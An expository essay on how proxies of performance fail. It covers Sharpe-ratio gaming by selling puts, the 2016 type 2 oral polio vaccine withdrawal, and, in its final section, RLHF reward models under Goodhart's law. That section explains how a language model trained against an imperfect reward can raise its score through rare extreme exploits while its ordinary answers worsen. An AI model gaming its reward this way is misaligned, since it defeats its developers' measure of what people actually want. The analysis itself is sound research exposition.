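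In more realistic models, where the index can take any value, the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio limits its gains but not its losses. Goetzmann and colleagues considered an index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%. The index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and the highest possible ratio was 0.748. A manager could reach 0.743 with just two kinds of option, by selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the index's starting level and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it for each unit of the index held. Once the index has fallen by 12%, the fund loses about 3.6 points for each further point the index falls. With monthly instead of yearly returns, the same method raises the ratio only from 0.192 to 0.194.

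Managers can also exploit the ratio after a bad start. If a fund's average excess return so far is negative, its manager can maximize the ratio for the whole period by borrowing as much as possible to make larger bets for the rest of it.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed in 1998 to have the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. The fund told the Art Institute of Chicago that it could make 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and would lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. It seems to have relied partly on selling puts on American stock indexes. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

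### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a record could look. He applied a simple rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Each month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500 with up to three months to expiry and strikes about 7% below the index. It started with $10 million and sold roughly as many puts as its collateral allowed.

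| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 32% while the index lost 14%. These losses were a warning, but the fund gained 27% in October and 23% in November and ended the year up 87%, so an investor could easily have taken the episode as proof that the fund survives crises.

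Lo's list of the fund's positions suggests otherwise. In December 1991, with the S&P 500 at 387, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360, each covering 100 units of the index, for about $1.1 million. If the index had been down about 19%, below 312, when the puts expired in March, the payout would have used up the premium and the entire $10 million. The index had fallen by about 20% on a single day in October 1987.

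Anyone inspecting a fund's holdings can recognize a list of sold puts, but may miss the same risk when the fund creates it without options. Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, holds no options. It trades 500 securities according to a formula that reproduces the payoff of a sold put, and its weekly positions look like those of a manager who buys when prices fall and sells when they rise.

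### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for a record that lacks a rare event which investors had good reason to expect. Before 1976, Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar, but peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest was payment for the risk of a devaluation. The devaluation didn't come until August 1976, so lending in pesos looked like free profit in the record up to then. A peso problem can arise even if everyone in the market estimates the risk correctly, because the average return over a period without the event still misstates the expected return. Some commentators use the term "Taleb distribution", after Nassim Taleb, for returns that combine frequent small gains with rare and very large losses.

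Goetzmann and colleagues suspect that peso problems may affect any investment industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios. They also point out that a market that closes after a crash will show good returns for as long as it exists. Lo notes a related bias in hedge fund databases, few of which keep the histories of funds that have shut down. An investor who looks up a strategy's average performance may therefore see only the funds that have not yet had a rare, severe loss.

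### The collapse of XIV

On February 5, 2018, XIV, an investment note from the bank Credit Suisse, lost most of its value. It tracked a short position in futures on the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the coming month. Holders gained when those futures fell and lost when they rose. Like sellers of puts, they made money when markets were calm and were exposed to sudden shocks.

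On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987 and far more than a fall of that size would normally cause (Bank for International Settlements, *The equity market turbulence of 5 February*, 2018). Volatility in currencies and interest rates moved by much less, according to Maizels's Bank of England blog post *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018). Both accounts attribute part of the jump in the VIX to the way volatility products adjusted their positions at the end of each day.

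Suppose an inverse product like XIV has $100 in assets and a short position of $100 in VIX futures. If the futures rise by 10%, it loses $10 and has $90 left, but its short position has grown to $110. It must buy $20 of futures to bring the short position down to $90. A product designed to return twice the daily gain on VIX futures would start with $100 in assets and $200 of futures. After the same rise, it has $120 in assets and $220 of futures. It needs $240 of futures, so it must also buy $20. Both products therefore have to buy after a rise, even though they hold opposite positions, and their buying pushes the price up further.

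Other traders knew this and seem to have started bidding up the price at about 3:30 p.m. At 4:08 p.m., about 116,000 contracts, or about a quarter of the market, traded within one minute. XIV fell by 84% according to the BIS, and by 96% according to a Reuters report that the law firm Cohen Milstein (2021) republished. Its terms allowed Credit Suisse to end the note after a daily loss of 80% or more, and the bank did so. Holders therefore could not wait for a recovery, unlike an investor in Lo's fund in 1998.

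The cause of the note's collapse is partly in dispute. Investors who claim losses of $1.8 billion sued Credit Suisse, alleging that it deliberately caused the collapse through its own trading and made at least $475 million from it. An appeals court revived the suit in April 2021 without deciding whether the allegations were true.

According to the BIS, the trade's success had made it more dangerous. The VIX futures market grew from about 180,000 contracts in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017, and the assets of four large volatility products reached about $4 billion. The issuers marketed such products for short-term hedging, but many investors used them as long-term bets that volatility would stay low. A larger product has to buy more futures after the same shock. Even a careful estimate based on earlier data would have reflected a market in which this buying was too small to matter much.

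### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Risk managers have measures based directly on losses. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small stated chance, here 2.5%, of exceeding over a given period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The table gives both measures for the fund from the start of the section and two other invented funds.

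| Possible monthly results | VaR | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| +1% (99% of the time) or −100% (1%) | None: a gain of 1% | 39.4% |
| +1% (97%) or −5% (3%) | 5% | 5% |
| +1% (99%) or −15% (1%) | None: a gain of 1% | 5.4% |

VaR makes the second fund look the most dangerous, although it can never lose more than 5% in a month. The first fund has a 1% chance of losing everything, but this is below VaR's 2.5% cutoff, so VaR doesn't reflect it. Expected shortfall does, because it averages the worst 2.5% of cases. These consist of the 1% in which the fund loses everything and another 1.5% in which it gains 1%, so the average loss is (1 × 100 − 1.5 × 1) / 2.5, or 39.4%.

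A limit on VaR can also make the tail worse. If a new rule caps VaR at 3%, the manager of the second fund can comply by rearranging its bets into those of the third. Losses cost 0.15% a month on average in both, but they now come a third as often and are three times as large. A 5% cap on expected shortfall would allow the second fund and block the third. The economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro derived a similar result in 2001 for an investor under a VaR limit. The investor insures against middling losses but leaves the worst ones uncovered because they are the most expensive to insure. In a crash, this investor may lose more than one with no limit.

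The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided in 2016 to replace VaR at the 1% level with expected shortfall at the 2.5% level in the models that determine how much capital banks must hold for their trading. For returns that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when the tail is heavier. Countries have been slow to adopt it. Canada and Japan began applying the new rules to large banks in 2024, but in 2025 the European Union postponed its start to January 2027.

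Neither measure can reflect a tail that is missing from the data. Both VaR and expected shortfall show a gain of 1% when calculated from the first fund's 60 clean months. Lo points out that an analyst would need 475 years of observations to estimate a 5% annual probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Analysts often avoid needing so much data by assuming that returns follow a bell curve, but hedge fund returns tend to have many more extreme values than a bell curve allows.

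Correlations cause similar trouble for an investor who spreads money over many funds. In one of Lo's models, a shock hits all funds at once with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in any period. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations, the measured correlation between two funds is about 0.01, which makes the portfolio look very well diversified, but the correlation rises to about 0.91 when the shock comes.

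### Stress tests and a measure that resists manipulation

A stress test estimates what a portfolio would lose in a particular scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. The calculation above for Capital Decimation Partners is a simple example, showing that the fund would have nothing left if the index fell by 20% before the puts expired. Because a stress test requires only knowledge of the positions, and works even when the record contains no crash, it is the most useful of these checks against a seller of puts.

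A stress test depends on someone choosing a bad enough scenario, and on the portfolio's losses following from it in a predictable way. A test of XIV that assumed a 4% fall in shares and the usual response of the VIX would have missed most of the loss, because buying by XIV and similar products helped to cause it. Making a decision from the result also requires an estimate of the scenario's probability, and a break-even calculation can show how precise that estimate has to be.

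In 2007, the same four economists who had worked out how to maximize the Sharpe ratio proposed a measure that managers without skill could not expect to raise. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

score = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + r) / (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) ).

Here r is the fund's return in each period, f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, usually set between 2 and 4. The score can be read as a yearly return above the safe rate after a deduction for risk. With ρ = 3, each period counts as one divided by the square of its growth factor. A month that gains 1% counts as 0.98, one that loses half the money counts as 4, and one that loses 90% counts as 100, so a single disaster can outweigh a long run of good months.

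A fund that gains 1% a month for 59 months and then loses 50% has lost its investors about 10% overall, but its average monthly return is still +0.15% and its annual Sharpe ratio is about +0.08. Its manipulation-proof score is −18% a year, down from +12% before the crash. The formula uses only the returns that have occurred, so its protection applies to the average over all possible records, including those with a crash, and a lucky record can still score well.

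The penalty for a moderate tail is also small. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, simulated funds with a volatility of 6% a month and ρ = 3. One unit of negative skewness, the standard measure of a lean toward large losses, increased the deduction for risk by about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of return a year. The penalty was larger for more volatile funds and for higher values of ρ.

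Another check is to look for unusually smooth records. The doubt ratio, which Rácz also describes, is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one. A very high value means that only an extremely cautious investor would have declined to borrow money to invest more in the fund. Brown and colleagues found values above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of those as suspicious. The fund at the start of this section would have an infinite doubt ratio after five perfect years. But Capital Decimation Partners, with an average monthly return of 3.7% and a standard deviation of 5.8%, would score no more than about 23 and pass easily.

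Changing managers' pay instead of the measure also has limits, according to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*. The paper concludes that managers without skill can exploit any contract meant to reward superior performance, and can still collect a substantial share of the fees when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize bad results.

### When selling crash insurance is a sound business

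Selling protection against disasters is not wrong in itself. Somebody has to bear the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and Lo points out that reinsurance companies do so knowingly, with estimates of the probabilities and enough capital to pay claims. Buyers of puts also get protection they value, and they may reasonably pay more for it than it pays out on average.

*Performance Maximization of Actively Managed Funds* (Guasoni, Huberman and Wang, 2010) studies how much a manager without skill can gain by selling options on a benchmark index. If the options are priced according to standard theory, the apparent advantage is small, and distinguishing it from chance would take thousands of monthly observations. The advantage becomes large and statistically significant when option prices imply more volatility than the index later shows. Guasoni and colleagues offer this gap as the explanation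 for why selling S&P 500 options has been profitable in practice. Some of the return is therefore payment for bearing risk rather than a sign of skill.

Capital Decimation Partners might even have a positive expected value. If it earned 3.7% in every month it survived, it would have to be ruined about once every 45 months for its average return to fall to the index's 1.4%. Suppose, as a guess, that ruin comes once in 200 months. The average return is then about 3.2% a month, still well above the index's, but the bet is so large relative to the fund's capital that an investor who leaves everything in the fund for 20 years has a 70% chance of losing it all.

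A manager could correct this by selling a fifth as many puts and keeping the rest of the money in safe assets. The excess returns would be about a fifth as large, and the crash that would have wiped out the original fund would cost about 20% of the capital. The Sharpe ratio would be the same for both funds, because dividing every excess return by five also divides the standard deviation by five.

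## The withdrawal of the type 2 oral polio vaccine in 2016

Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched from an oral vaccine against all three types of poliovirus to one against types 1 and 3 only. The planners knew that type 2 virus might then spread among children who had no protection against it. A fund that sells crash insurance can limit its losses by making a smaller bet, but the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, did not think it could limit the risk by making the switch on a smaller scale. The planners modeled the risk, set conditions for going ahead and stockpiled vaccine for outbreaks. Over the next eight years, type 2 virus descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than 3,300 children, about ten times as many as in the six years before the switch.

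### A live vaccine and its two rare harms

The oral vaccine contains weakened live polioviruses that multiply in a child's intestine. The child gains immunity in the gut as well as in the blood, so is less likely to pass on poliovirus later. The vaccine virus also spreads to close contacts and immunizes some of them. The alternative, an injection of killed virus, protects recipients well against paralysis but does much less to stop them from carrying and spreading the virus, particularly where sanitation is poor.

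The live viruses in the oral vaccine mutate as they multiply and can regain the ability to damage nerves. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* gives rates for the two resulting harms. The vaccine paralyzes about one or two recipients or their contacts per million people vaccinated. About once per 500 million people vaccinated, the virus circulates long enough among people without immunity to start an outbreak, and by then it spreads and paralyzes as readily as wild polio. Over many vaccinations, the number of people paralyzed directly by the vaccine is fairly predictable, but the number paralyzed in an outbreak depends on how far it spreads.

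Outbreaks of type 2 are also hard to notice. Only about 1 infection in 2,000 leads to paralysis, compared with 1 in 200 for type 1, so thousands of people may carry the virus before a doctor sees a case. Investigators therefore test sewage too. They estimate a strain's age by counting its mutations, which build up at about ten a year in the stretch of genome they compare.

### Why the withdrawal looked clearly good

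Wild type 2 virus last appeared in 1999, and a global commission certified its eradication in September 2015. From then on, the type 2 part of the vaccine could protect people only against viruses descended from it. According to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*, it caused over 90% of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38% of the cases of paralysis in vaccine recipients and their contacts.

Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, put the second group at 200 to 400 cases a year for all three types, so type 2 caused at most about 150 a year. Vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks added 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016, or about 50 a year. Diop, Asghar and colleagues (2017), in *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2 after Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Type 2*, counted outbreaks in five countries in 2015.

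Some of these outbreaks were a side effect of an earlier improvement. From 2005, vaccination campaigns increasingly used vaccines without type 2, because these worked better against the remaining wild types. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2015) explain in *Health and economic consequences of different options* that this left gaps in type 2 immunity. Their model predicted about 75 type 2 cases in vaccine recipients and their contacts from 2015 to 2019 if the withdrawal went ahead in April 2016, and about 210 if countries kept using all three types until April 2019. Neither plan led to outbreaks in the model, but they assumed that countries would keep holding frequent vaccination campaigns.

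All countries had to stop together, because those that still used the type 2 vaccine could export its virus to those that had stopped.

### The conditions for going ahead

*Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies* (Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan, 2023) lists five prerequisites for the withdrawal from a 2012 modeling study: a vaccine stockpile, an emergency response plan, high type 2 immunity in every country, an end to existing outbreaks, and plans for surveillance, containment and vaccine supply. Later modeling put the chance of success at about 94% if countries followed the recommended response to outbreaks.

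The planners therefore had an estimate for the left tail, but it depended on the outbreak response. In the model behind *Managing the risk of circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus during the endgame*, failing to hold extra type 2 campaigns before the withdrawal led to one outbreak with just over 50 cases. The model assumed an aggressive response, which contained the outbreak in about three and a half months with about 120 million doses. *Characterization of outbreak response strategies and potential vaccine stockpile needs* also warned that the live vaccine used against an outbreak might itself spread to other areas.

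Modelers disagreed on some points. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that a group at Imperial College London at first advised caution about the extra campaigns, using a model that left out the type 2 virus that routine vaccination was already releasing. GPEI also required a dose of injected vaccine in every country before the withdrawal. Thompson's group had not recommended this requirement. It thought the injection would do little to stop transmission and might delay detection of outbreaks by preventing the paralysis that reveals them.

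Early evaluations found that the program had largely met its conditions. Molodecky and Sutter later checked them again:

| Condition | What they found | Could planners have known in April 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication of wild type 2 virus | Met | Yes |
| Enough of the replacement oral vaccine | Met | Yes |
| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Not met: a strain in Borno, Nigeria | Barely: the report came on April 28 |
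| Surveillance able to find such strains | Not met: seven undetected strains | Not fully |
| High type 2 immunity everywhere | Gaps in high-risk areas, and no agreed threshold | Partly: researchers had found gaps in 2015 |
| Injected vaccine in every country that relied on the oral one | Not met: about half of the required supply | Yes, by 2015 |
| Stockpile for outbreaks | Not met: 519 million doses, against 750 million in the first plan | Yes |

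The last column is a judgment based on the dates in the evaluation. The conditions that GPEI met mostly concerned certification, licensing, supply of the replacement vaccine and coordination of the withdrawal date. It tended to miss the conditions that would have kept an outbreak small.

Some conditions were also too vague to stop the withdrawal. Under the condition on existing outbreaks, a persistent strain found between March and September 2015 would have delayed the withdrawal by at least a year, but it included no instructions for a strain found in the following seven months. Molodecky and Sutter describe this condition as "largely met" in their main text and not met in an annex.

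The checks on immunity had gaps too. In August 2015, *Population Immunity against Serotype-2 Poliomyelitis Leading up to the Global Withdrawal* estimated local immunity in the two countries with the highest risk, Nigeria and Pakistan. It did not include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which later had more cases than either.

### What happened after the withdrawal

For two years the results looked good. Only four countries had infections, and two of them, Pakistan and Syria, quickly stopped their outbreaks. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success, but challenges remain*, Roland Sutter, who worked on polio policy at WHO and later co-wrote the evaluation, called the withdrawal a major achievement. But the virus kept spreading in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and crossed from there into neighboring countries.

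| Period (May to April) | Type 2 outbreak cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average year from 2010 to the withdrawal | About 50 | 15 over the whole period |
| Year 3 (2018–19) | 84 | 7 |
| Year 4 (2019–20) | 544 | 21 |
| Year 5 (2020–21) | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| Year 6 (2021–22) | 758 | 20 |
| Year 7 (2022–23) | 601 | 20 |

By May 2024, the virus had reached 53 countries and paralyzed children in 43 of them. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for about 40% of the cases. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion on outbreak response.

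Several strains had been circulating unnoticed when the withdrawal began. One in the Philippines probably dated from March 2014, but nobody found it until June 2019, when it had 64 mutations. Molodecky and Sutter also blame a rush to meet the immunity condition in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. After almost a year without a national campaign, the country held two in March and April 2016, which they argue released vaccine virus into a population with too little immunity. However, their annex estimates that the country's first known strain began around November 2015, before either campaign.

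### The response that the plan relied on

The 94% estimate assumed a much stronger response than most countries carried out. Thompson and colleagues compare the two:

| | Recommended before the withdrawal | Typical afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of vaccination | 4 to 6 | 2, plus 2 more if the virus kept spreading |
| Area, where the virus spreads easily | The whole surrounding block of about 100 million people | The outbreak area and four neighboring areas |
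| Share of children reached per round | 80% | 15% to 80% |
| Ages | Under 5, or everyone born since the withdrawal if that covers more people | Under 5 |

Planners had expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that. Molodecky and Sutter find that the number of outbreaks left over from the old vaccine was close to this forecast, but the plan did not allow for a failure to stop them. By 2018, according to *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation*, 11 countries had needed 126 million doses of type 2 vaccine. Manufacturers had already stopped making more in bulk because of rules for containing live type 2 virus.

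Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but countries used about 110 million doses in each year. In the fourth year, 42% of detections were outside the areas where countries had recently vaccinated, and 44% were in places that waited more than three months for their next campaign.

The vaccine used to stop type 2 outbreaks could also start new ones, because it contained live type 2 virus. A small or poorly run campaign can leave many children unvaccinated, and the vaccine virus can then spread among them. Of 26 separate strains found in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the eight years after the withdrawal, 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. The country used about 259 million doses in that period, or about 12 million for each new strain, although some of the strains came from vaccine used before the withdrawal. The worldwide estimate of one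 outbreak per 500 million people vaccinated was therefore a poor guide to the risk in a country with low coverage and falling immunity.

In 2021 GPEI introduced nOPV2, a type 2 vaccine engineered to be more genetically stable. Some countries had postponed campaigns to wait for it, which gave the virus more time to spread. GPEI reports that countries have used more than 1.2 billion doses. The vaccine's risk is lower, but by May 2024 it had started at least 15 new strains, which caused 94 cases. Thompson and colleagues also point out that its virus spreads less from person to person, so campaigns may need to reach more children to stop an outbreak. In their simulations, with the response that countries actually carried out, even having nOPV2 before 2016 would not have made success likely.

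According to GPEI, type 2 cases fell by about 60% from their 2020 peak to 2023 and continued to fall in 2024, but the outbreaks have not ended. In February 2026, Reuters' *WHO prequalifies new polio vaccine to boost global outbreak response* reported that WHO had approved another nOPV2 product for purchase by UN agencies. Two months earlier, global leaders had pledged $1.9 billion for eradication, despite recent budget cuts.

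### Would continued use have been worse?

The evaluation compares cases before and after the withdrawal, but judging the decision requires comparing the outcome with what continued use would have caused over the same eight years. If outbreaks had continued at their earlier average of 50 cases a year, they would have caused about 400 cases. Paralysis in vaccine recipients and their contacts would have added about 45 cases a year by Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens's model, or up to about 150 by the higher estimate above. On these assumptions, continued use would have paralyzed about 760 to 1,600 people.

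The actual figure of more than 3,300 is two to four times as high, and it omits anyone directly paralyzed by the vaccine used against outbreaks. Continued use would have been equally bad only if its outbreaks had caused 260 to 370 cases a year, five to seven times the earlier average. Some increase was likely, since GPEI was cutting back preventive campaigns and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted vaccination. But a sustained increase of that size seems unlikely with routine programs still giving children type 2 vaccine. The withdrawal therefore probably caused more paralysis than it prevented through 2024.

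### A bad decision or bad execution?

Molodecky and Sutter call the withdrawal a failure and attribute it above all to the inability to stop outbreaks. The other main cause they give is that GPEI's leaders did not recognize how serious the problem had become. The April 2024 draft, *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)*, called the withdrawal "an unqualified failure" and referred to the leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to see the problem. The final version dropped "unqualified" and "unwillingness."

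GPEI accepts the shortcomings the evaluation found and calls it independent, but both evaluators had worked on the withdrawal. Sutter had been responsible for developing the policy at WHO, and Molodecky had estimated type 2 immunity before the withdrawal and belonged to GPEI's task team on the risks. People in that position may find it easier to criticize the execution than the decision. Thompson and colleagues have a similar interest, since they conclude that following their own group's advice could have ended transmission, even with the weaker immunity that existed in 2016. Still, the gap between the planned and actual campaigns is well documented, and large, fast responses worked in Pakistan and Syria.

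Poor execution does not settle whether the decision was sound, because a planner has to estimate how well others will carry out the plan. Suppose that success would have meant no type 2 cases over eight years, and failure would have meant the 3,300 that occurred. The withdrawal then breaks even against continued use when

probability of failure = cases under continued use / 3,300,

which is between 23% and 48%. A 6% risk of failure was well below either figure, so the withdrawal was a good decision if the recommended response was certain. If failure was certain without that response, the planners needed to be at least 55% to 82% confident that countries would carry it out. Such confidence was hard to justify with a reduced stockpile, half the injected vaccine and a history of weak vaccination programs in the highest-risk areas.

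The withdrawal could also have been delayed. By the same estimates, a three-year delay would have led to between 285 and about 600 more cases, and would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of failure by more than 9 to 18 percentage points. In 2015, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens questioned whether the April 2016 date was feasible, but they also warned that a delay would carry risks to the program and its reputation.

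Extra time would have helped only if countries had used it to meet the conditions. A common measure of how well a vaccination program works is coverage with three doses of the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, this coverage fell from 70% in 2016 to 65% in 2022. A better use of the delay might have been to rebuild the stockpile and hold more campaigns in the places with known gaps.

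### Setting conditions and keeping a way back

A check for the next withdrawal would start by listing the conditions under which severe harm stays unlikely, with a threshold for each and a way to measure it. Instead of "high immunity", it would require a minimum level of immunity in every high-risk district, and it would accept a response plan only after countries had shown that they could stop outbreaks with it. Someone with the authority to postpone the withdrawal would then verify the conditions before the planned date. Molodecky and Sutter propose much of this for the eventual withdrawal of types 1 and 3, including a requirement that no vaccine-derived strain of any type still be circulating persistently.

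They also want GPEI to define failure in advance, review progress every three months and decide after two years whether the withdrawal has succeeded. A decision based on case counts could have been wrong in 2018, when only four countries had infections, and even the 84 cases in the third year were not far above the old average. Checking whether countries were stopping outbreaks within six months would have given an earlier warning. Six months after the withdrawal, the modelers Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, found that type 2 virus was still circulating where countries had not held enough campaigns beforehand. They warned that a weak response carried a high risk of uncontrolled outbreaks that would force countries to restart the oral vaccine.

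Countries never resumed routine use of the type 2 vaccine. The models had included that option, and *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* describes a later version with a threshold of 5,000 cases. Under that rule, even the outcome that the evaluation calls a failure would not yet have triggered a restart. A restart would also have been hard to carry out, because the containment rules had ended bulk production. Restarting also becomes riskier over time, as more children grow up without type 2 immunity in the gut, and a live vaccine given to only some of them can start more outbreaks. A workable plan for restarting therefore needs a low threshold and continued vaccine production. Molodecky and Sutter recommend committing to buy outbreak vaccine for more than five years after the next withdrawal, and restarting that period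 after every outbreak.

The next withdrawal could have a more severe worst case. Type 2 virus paralyzes about 1 in 2,000 people it infects, so 3,300 cases imply about 6.6 million infections. The same number of type 1 infections would paralyze about 33,000 people.

Molodecky and Sutter therefore suggest withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific. Each step would put fewer people at risk than a global withdrawal, and GPEI could learn from the first. However, regions that stopped early would be exposed to vaccine virus from those that continued, which is why all countries stopped at once in 2016. Starting with the lowest-risk regions reduces that danger, but GPEI would learn little there about how the withdrawal would go in the places where the last one failed.

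## Language models trained against a learned reward

Developers of language models apply a proxy repeatedly, adjusting the model slightly each time so that it scores higher, whereas GPEI withdrew the type 2 vaccine in a single step. Mathematicians can describe this repeated selection quite precisely, and several have worked out the conditions under which it stops helping or starts to do harm.

### How the training works

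A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then usually make it more useful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number. In a common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

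1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)),

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73% and a lead of five points to 99%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward is only a proxy for what people want. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons by fallible people, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything they compared. Developers therefore charge the language model for departing from the original one. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of

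ln(probability of the answer now / probability under the original model).

It is zero if nothing has changed. If the model gave only a tenth of its former answers, each ten times as often, it would be ln 10, or 2.3. The training aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of departing from the original.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a stronger one that stood in for true preferences. As training continued, performance under the stronger model eventually fell.

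### Reward as true value plus error

Let U be the reward of an answer, V its true value and X the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose first that V and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σV² and σX². We want to find the expected true value of an answer whose reward is u.

Choose a number b so that V − bU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is σV², because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is σV² + σX². So b must be σV² / (σV² + σX²). For variables that are jointly normal, zero correlation means independence, so the average of V − bU is zero whatever the reward. It follows that

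E[V | U = u] = u × σV² / (σV² + σX²).

If the error has four times the variance of the true value, an answer with a reward of 10 has an expected true value of 2, so the reward overstates it by 8. This overstatement grows as the reward rises. But in this mild, regressional form of Goodhart's law, the expected true value rises too, so harder selection always helps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between reward and true value falls toward zero among the highest-scoring answers. However, it falls extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case benign because true value keeps growing even as the reward becomes less informative about it.

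### Heavy-tailed error

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas found that if the error has a heavy tail, the average true value of the answers that qualify instead returns to the average for all answers as the required reward rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for an error that is subexponential, independent of the true value, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true value. Subexponential means roughly that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.

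An invented example shows why. Half of all answers have a true value of +1 and half have −1. The error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³.

| Reward must exceed | Share of answers that qualify | Average true value of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.78 |
| 11 | 1 in 1,270 | 0.27 |
| 101 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 |

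A good answer gets a reward above 101 only if its error is above 100, and a bad one only if its error is above 102. The larger error is 94% as likely as the smaller one, so a reward this high hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If the error were normal with the same mean and variance, the average true value would instead climb toward 1 and stay there.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", but they mean only that the selection produces no gain over the starting model. In the table, the average true value ends near zero, where it began. By this measure, a developer would have wasted the training but done no harm.

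El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that heavy tails can help. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest rewards are an excellent guide to true value, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from real value than from error. The same reasoning supports funding charities with extremely high estimated benefits, if the true benefits have a heavier tail than the errors in the estimates.

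### What the KL penalty can prevent

Keeping only the answers above a threshold roughly approximates training, so Kwa and colleagues also studied the KL penalty. They prove that if rewards have a heavy upper tail under the original model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

Their proof constructs such a model. Take all the answers with a reward above some high level t, and raise their combined probability to c/t. The average reward goes up by roughly c or more, because each of these answers scores more than t. The KL divergence is approximately

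(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / original probability].

As t grows, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. In a heavy tail, the original probability falls too slowly for the logarithm to offset the shrinking first factor, so their product goes to zero.

In the example above, rewards over 1,000 have a probability of about one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and only 0.15 to the KL divergence. Rewards over a million have a probability of about one in 10^18. Raising that to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average reward, but only 0.0003 to the KL divergence. If the tail were light, with the chance of exceeding x equal to e^−x, either change would add about 10 to the average reward and about 10 to the KL divergence.

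This theorem applies to language models because they build an answer one piece of text at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true value without limit.

The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad models with a tiny KL divergence exist, but training may never find one. Training reinforces answers that the model produces, and an answer with a probability of one in 10^18 will not turn up. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to grow during training. They worry more about developers who hold it at a fixed level. Once the average reward is large, a model trained this way can raise the reward further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can offset the added divergence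 by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

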